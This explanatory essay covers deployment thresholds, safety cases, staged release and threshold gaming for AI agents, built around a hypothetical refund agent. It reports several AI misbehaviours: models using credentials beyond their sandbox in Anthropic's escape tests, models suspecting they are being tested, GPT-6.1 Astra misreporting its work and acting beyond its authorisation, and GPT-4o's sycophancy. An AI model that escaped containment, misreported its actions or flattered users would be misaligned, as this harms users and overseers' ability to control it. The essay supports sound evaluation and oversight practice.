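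At the refund desk, the tool that looks up orders could take the customer's identity from the login instead of from the agent. It would return only that customer's orders, so the agent would never receive another customer's orders to disclose. A program could test the tool with a million queries at little cost, because the queries don't involve an AI model.

The agent could still reveal one customer's details to another by other routes. Staff may have written one customer's address in the notes on another's order, or the harness may carry over details from an earlier chat. The shop has to close each route separately.

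Technical limits also fail, and capable agents are good at finding the faults. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model OpenAI was training got limited internet access through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from an earlier breach that isolation alone is not enough, and says that teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to break out. The shop should likewise have people and agents attack its lookup tool, because ordinary requests may never expose a fault.

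### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require one for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The shop's case for "at most one disclosure a year" might rest on five claims:

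| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Code inspection and a million automated queries |
| The agent keeps nothing from one customer to the next | Harness settings, and tests with planted names |
| Replies go only to the customer's verified address | Restrictions in the email tool |
| The agent rarely seeks other customers' data | 30,000 clean test requests |
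| There are no other routes | Attacks by outsiders who did not design the system |

A reader can challenge each claim separately, which is impossible with a single pass rate. The last claim is the weakest because testing can't cover routes that nobody has thought of.

A safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the danger. Those who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An organisation that has already decided to deploy an agent may make the same assumption, so someone with no stake in the release should try to refute its safety case.

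Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this form. It makes eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with what their developers intend. Three of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered the right threats. The contents also list reasons why the argument might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

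For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic assessed only what had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model's greater abilities weakened three of the eight claims, but that Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held. thezvi broadly agrees, but fears that a company that only assesses the latest change each time will keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible.

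### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Anthropic also published results from testing its models for unsafe behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios. The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In most scenarios, the agent could finish the task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

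The drop from about 700 scenarios to about 56 is far too large to be luck, so the new model does behave better than the old one in this test. But the comparison is norm-referenced, so it doesn't show that 3.1% is acceptable. If Mythos 5 had scored 90%, a successor at 35% would also have looked much safer.

To judge whether this rate is acceptable, a company also needs to know how often its agents meet such an opening and how much harm results when they use it. Suppose its agents do a million tasks a month. If one task in 10,000 has a comparable opening, a rate of 3.1% means about three unauthorised uses a month. If one in 100 does, it means 310. The three could still do more harm than the 310 if they involved stolen passwords and the 310 involved only harmless log files.

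The rate also depends on what counts as unsafe. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test with the same basic design, in which the agent gets a routine job and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) gives the results for the newest models, including Mythos 5.2. These models looked or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but in only 0.6–1.6% did they use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. A 2% threshold would fail them under the first definition and pass them under the second.

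According to Infobae, Anthropic says the Siren rates are not estimates of how often this happens in real use. The company chose security faults that were easy to find and switched off its products' safeguards. It also cannot fully explain why the newest models do better. These models often suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic does not know whether that is why they stayed inside.

Other figures suggest that suspicion of being tested is not the whole explanation. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice about as often for Opus 5.5 (36%) as for Mythos 5.1 (35%), according to cheema. Yet in the weakened sandbox, Opus 5.5 used outside resources in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The audits used different scenarios, so this is only weak evidence.

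For a company that deploys agents, the most useful result may be the effect of its own settings. Describing the sandbox and adding six rules to the agent's instructions cut attempts to reach outside it by 68–96%. This is not a hard limit, because the agent can still break the rules.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low". thezvi accepts this rating but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological and cyber risks.

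One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical. Under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, extra requirements apply once AI doubles the speed of its AI research. Thezvi reports that the research organisation METR estimated the factor at 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2. The estimate is below the threshold of 2, but the interval includes 2. A pass or fail rule must therefore specify whether such an uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold.

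When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it stated that the model had not doubled the company's progress. thezvi objects that an interval reaching 2.28 cannot rule out a doubling. A safety gate should require ruling it out. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

### OpenAI's release decisions

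On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

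The model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. OpenAI still held the model back and did not let the gain in persistence offset the failures, which is how a hard gate should work. Jain gave no figure for the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether it had to reach an absolute level or only be no worse than GPT-6 Astra.

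In November, OpenAI set out what it requires before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to public release. Each step needs a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The company has also introduced safety cases. Its older *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of models with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

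| What the developer limits | What it has made public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI speeding up its own research | A factor of 2 |
| Anthropic: unsafe high-stakes behaviour | A rating in words |
| OpenAI: risks from highly capable models | "Sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI: honesty and staying within authorisation | An "extremely high bar" |
| OpenAI: time to stop a research model's output | 35 seconds after a halt order |

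Developers have reason to be wary of publishing a required pass rate for behaviour. A pass rate on artificial scenarios means little without knowing how often such situations arise in deployment and how much harm a failure would cause, and a public number would encourage teams to train models to that particular test. But if developers describe the threshold only in words, they can change it after seeing the results, and nobody outside would notice.

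Outside assessors could check the argument without a public pass rate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

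## Applying the threshold, releasing in stages and setting it again

When the test results arrive, somebody has to decide what the agent may do. By then the team that built it wants to release it and can easily find reasons why a narrow miss does not matter. The refund shop should therefore settle the rules before the test, in a dated record like this:

- **Requirements:** a lower confidence bound of at least 97% on requests handled correctly, 80% of replies within 30 seconds, and no disclosure of another customer's data
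- **Reasons:** the cost estimates and their ranges
- **Test:** the number of requests, the grader and the exact version of the agent
- **Decision:** made by the manager who answers for refund losses, not by the team that built the agent
- **Exceptions:** only from the shop's director, in writing, for at most a month, and never for disclosures

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes similar rules for agents that change their own instructions or tools. Under these rules, testers freeze the new version, then draw a fresh sample and judge the version by metrics and margins chosen in advance. Each mandatory check has an owner and a stated consequence of failure. The rules also suit changes made by people, though Lonkar has tried the statistics only in a simulation.

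The shop's record should also link each result to a decision:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A disclosure, or a lower bound below 95% | Refusal, until the team has repaired the agent or tested it further |
| A lower bound from 95% to just under 97% | Limited use, with refunds of up to $50 |
| Too many slow replies, but otherwise a pass | Limited use, for email requests only |
| Every requirement met | Staged release towards full use |

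An agent with a success rate between 95% and 97% is worth using if a failure costs $54, but perhaps not if it costs $174. A lower payment limit reduces the loss from each failure, so the shop can accept a lower success rate. Microsoft also accepts conditional deployment if the company documents and monitors the known gaps.

An exception should likewise narrow the agent's job rather than lower the threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets a strict rule for software that reads financial documents. If no confidence cut-off satisfies every limit, the system does not qualify to work alone, and nobody may relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors.

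Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an advisory group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders are under the most pressure to release, so the process depends heavily on whether the committee is willing to object.

Small changes don't need the director's attention. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against approving a new permission as lightly as a reworded instruction. It also warns against requiring a person to sign off on every change, because teams then look for ways around the process.

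### Separate requirements or one index

Some organisations average their metrics into one index and set a single threshold for it. Suppose the shop did this with two agents, P and Q, and gave correctness and speed equal weight:

| | Agent P | Agent Q | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 93% | 98% | 97% |
| Replies within 30 seconds | 99% | 85% | 80% |
| Average of the two | 96% | 91.5% | 95% |

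Agent P passes and agent Q fails when the shop judges them on their average, but the results are reversed when it sets separate requirements. Agent P mishandles 700 requests a month and agent Q mishandles 200. At $60 each, agent P's extra 500 failures cost the shop $30,000 a month.

Giving correctness 80% of the weight fixes this case, because agent P then scores 94.2% and agent Q scores 95.4%. But four points of speed still make up for one point of correctness, so an agent that is always fast and handles only 94% of requests correctly would score 95.2% and pass. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that, whatever the weights, one system can have a higher average than another and still be worse on the metric that matters most.

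Offsetting is reasonable when the weights reflect real losses. If a slow reply costs the shop $0.50 in goodwill, agent Q's 1,500 slow replies cost $750 a month and agent P's 100 cost $50, a difference that hardly affects the comparison. The cost formula for refunds already adds up different failures this way. The equal weights in the index were not based on what errors and delays cost.

*AgentPex*, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), uses a compromise:

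- final score = the lower of the weighted average and the worst score on any critical metric

With correctness as the critical metric, agent P's score drops to 93% and it fails. Agent Q still scores 91.5% and also fails, so the cap excludes the bad agent but does not help the good one pass.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Evaluators can then use an index to rank the agents that have met every requirement.

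Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, applied separate requirements to 38 test runs of a marketing assistant. To pass the gate, each version needed minimum levels of task success, memory for context, speed, safety and cited evidence. Two versions failed badly, and both would have passed without the cited evidence requirement. Two bad versions are too few to show what share the gate would miss. Maiorano also set the minimums below the assistant's usual scores, for example 80% for task success when it normally reached 92–95%. Such a gate can detect a new version that is much worse than the last, but it can't show whether the usual level is good enough for the job.

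### Releasing in stages

An agent that passes every test may still fail on live work, so organisations usually release it gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual order. After the offline tests, the agent runs in shadow mode, where it records what it would have done while the existing process still makes every decision. It then handles a small share of live cases, called a canary release, and takes over fully only after the operators have tested their monitoring and their procedure for returning to the old process.

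For the refund agent, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Result that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes decisions that staff do not see | At most 8 wrong decisions in 500 | 25 wrong decisions, or another customer's data in a draft |
| 5% live | Acts alone on 500 random requests a month; staff check every result | At most 8 failures in 500 | 25 failures, or one disclosure |
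| 25% live | Acts alone on 2,500 requests; staff check a random 500 | The same, and losses per failure close to the estimate | The same |
| Full use | Acts alone on all requests in the claim; staff check a random 500 a month | – | The same |

Shadow mode can catch failures that a test on held-out data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto hospital that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its discrimination was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection. When the team ran it on new patients without showing the predictions to their doctors, it labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, and its discrimination fell to 0.50, no better than guessing.

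The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was a change in image file format from JPEG to PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised discrimination to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. No patient's treatment had depended on the faulty predictions.

There is no standard way to run such a trial. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review of silent trials found large differences in how hospitals conduct them and what they measure. Shadow mode also suits an ultrasound model better than an agent that talks to customers. The refund agent would see customers' answers to questions that staff asked, so the shop would need live requests to learn whether the agent asks the right ones.

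A live trial reveals only the problems that someone measures. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It released the update to everyone over two days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI has promised to block future releases over such behaviour even when user tests look good.

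Withdrawing the agent also has to be practical. Restoring the old version took OpenAI about 24 hours. Lonkar points out that restoring old settings does not reverse what the agent has already done, so the shop could hold each refund for a day during the first live stage. The shop also needs enough trained staff to take the work back, which is about 17 requests a day when the agent handles 5% of them and about 333 at full use.

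### The first live month

In the 5% stage, the shop withdraws the agent as soon as staff have counted 25 failures. The limit has to be high enough that an acceptable agent rarely reaches it by bad luck. An agent with a true success rate of 97% averages 15 failures in 500 requests, and the chance that it reaches a limit of L is:

- false alarm = Σ C(500, x) × 0.03ˣ × 0.97⁵⁰⁰⁻ˣ, summed over x from L to 500

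The table compares this with the chance of stopping worse agents:

| Failures that trigger withdrawal | Agent at 97% (false alarm) | Agent at 95% | Agent at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5% | 76% | 99% |
| 25 | 1% | 53% | 97% |
| 30 | 0.03% | 18% | 83% |

With a limit of 25, the shop wrongly withdraws an agent at 97% about once in 100 such months. It withdraws an agent at 95% only about half the time, but keeping that agent costs little because it just breaks even. An agent at 93% would cost the shop $12,000 a month at full use but only about $600 at this stage.

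Staff can check the count of failures every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the count, unlike a success rate, never goes down.

The monthly limit is slow to catch a sudden fault. If a broken tool made the agent fail at 20% of requests, the agent would take about a week to reach the limit of 25 failures. The shop can add a second trigger of five failures in one day. An agent that succeeds on 97% of requests has only about a 0.3% chance of setting it off in a month.

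To move on to 25%, the agent may have at most 8 failures, which keeps the lower confidence bound on its success rate at or above 97%. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 93% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 98% has about a one in three chance. With 9 to 24 failures, the agent stays at 5% for another month, and the shop tightens the pass mark to allow for the second attempt.

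These figures assume that staff find every failure and that failures are independent. If staff missed 40% of the errors, they would count about 21 failures instead of 35 for an agent at 93%, and it would probably not be withdrawn. This is another reason to recheck a sample. If one faulty price list caused ten failures, even a good agent could reach the limit, but it would still make sense to pause the agent while someone corrects the list.

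### When to retest and when to change the threshold

The shop needs to retest the agent when the agent or its work changes, because the old results no longer apply. It also needs to set a new threshold when the consequences of failure change.

| Event | Retest | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instruction or tool | Yes | No |
| Higher payment limit | Yes | Yes, because failures cost more |
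| More complex requests | Yes | Only if failures also cost more |
| Changed wages, losses or law | No | Yes |
| No agent passes | No | No |
| A new model scores higher | No | No |

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts instructions, tools, permissions and approval policies as parts of the released version, so changing any of them creates a new version. The shop should test changes together as well as separately. OpenAI believes that several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

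A change in the mix of tasks is harder to notice because nobody decides to make it. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version tested on past tasks may not handle current ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests monitoring which tools an agent calls and retesting it when the pattern shifts. For example, if the refund agent started looking up bundle discounts three times as often, the shop would know that its test no longer matched its customers' requests.

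A new threshold does not always require new tests. Suppose a consumer law adds $60 to the average cost of a failure. The break-even rate rises from 95% to 96.5% (98% − 1.80/120), and the shop's cautious requirement rises from 97% to 97.25%. If the agent's lower bound was already 97.5%, the agent can continue without a retest.

The last two events don't change the cost of a failure, so the threshold stays the same. The shop may well switch to a new model that scores higher, but the old agent is still acceptable. Before approving any change to the threshold, the director should check that the reasons for it would hold even if nobody knew the agents' scores.

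OpenAI's April 2025 framework says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first determine that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The rule has some justification, because a second dangerous model may add less harm than the first. But if every developer followed it, the least careful one would lower the standard for all of them.

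A developer can also make its whole policy easier to change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the third version of Anthropic's safety policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can alter it at any time. This flexibility helps when the old rules were wrong, but outsiders need a dated explanation of each change to judge whether the company has learned something or just wants to release a model.

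### Gaming the threshold

The simplest way to cheat is to remove hard cases from the test, and Microsoft does not count the resulting rise in the score as an improvement. The shop can detect this by running an older version of the agent on the test before and after the change. If that version's score also rises, the test has become easier. Some cases are faulty and should be removed, but the person who chooses them should not know which agents failed them.

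Developers can also tune an agent to the test cases, and the agent then does much worse on fresh ones. This may be why the execution entry that led on the public tasks in IBM's AssetOpsBench competition dropped on the hidden tasks, although there were so few of those that luck may explain part of the drop. Lonkar recommends keeping a log of who has seen which results, and the shop could use it to tell when it needs fresh cases.

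If a developer keeps retrying until a version passes but reports fewer attempts, the test log and computing bill will still reflect the true number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and publish only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) notes that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 there before one release.

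Outsiders rarely see such logs, so Yang and Chen calculated how many undisclosed attempts a developer could have made before a published lead stopped being convincing. On another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they examined 394 leads of one model over the next. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had made only one attempt. One of the other three would no longer be convincing if the developer had tried three or more variants. A supplier should therefore have to declare how many versions it tried.

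Gaming is hardest to notice when a model improves only in the behaviour that the test measures, which can happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge the live trial, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. The warning came from expert testers, whose impressions had not been part of the training.

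The refund shop should similarly keep at least one measure that developers never use to improve the agent. If they tune the agent on customer ratings, for example, the shop can audit a random sample of refunds and count how many customers come back with the same problem. If wrong refunds or repeat contacts rise along with ratings, the agent has become better at pleasing customers but worse at handling their requests.
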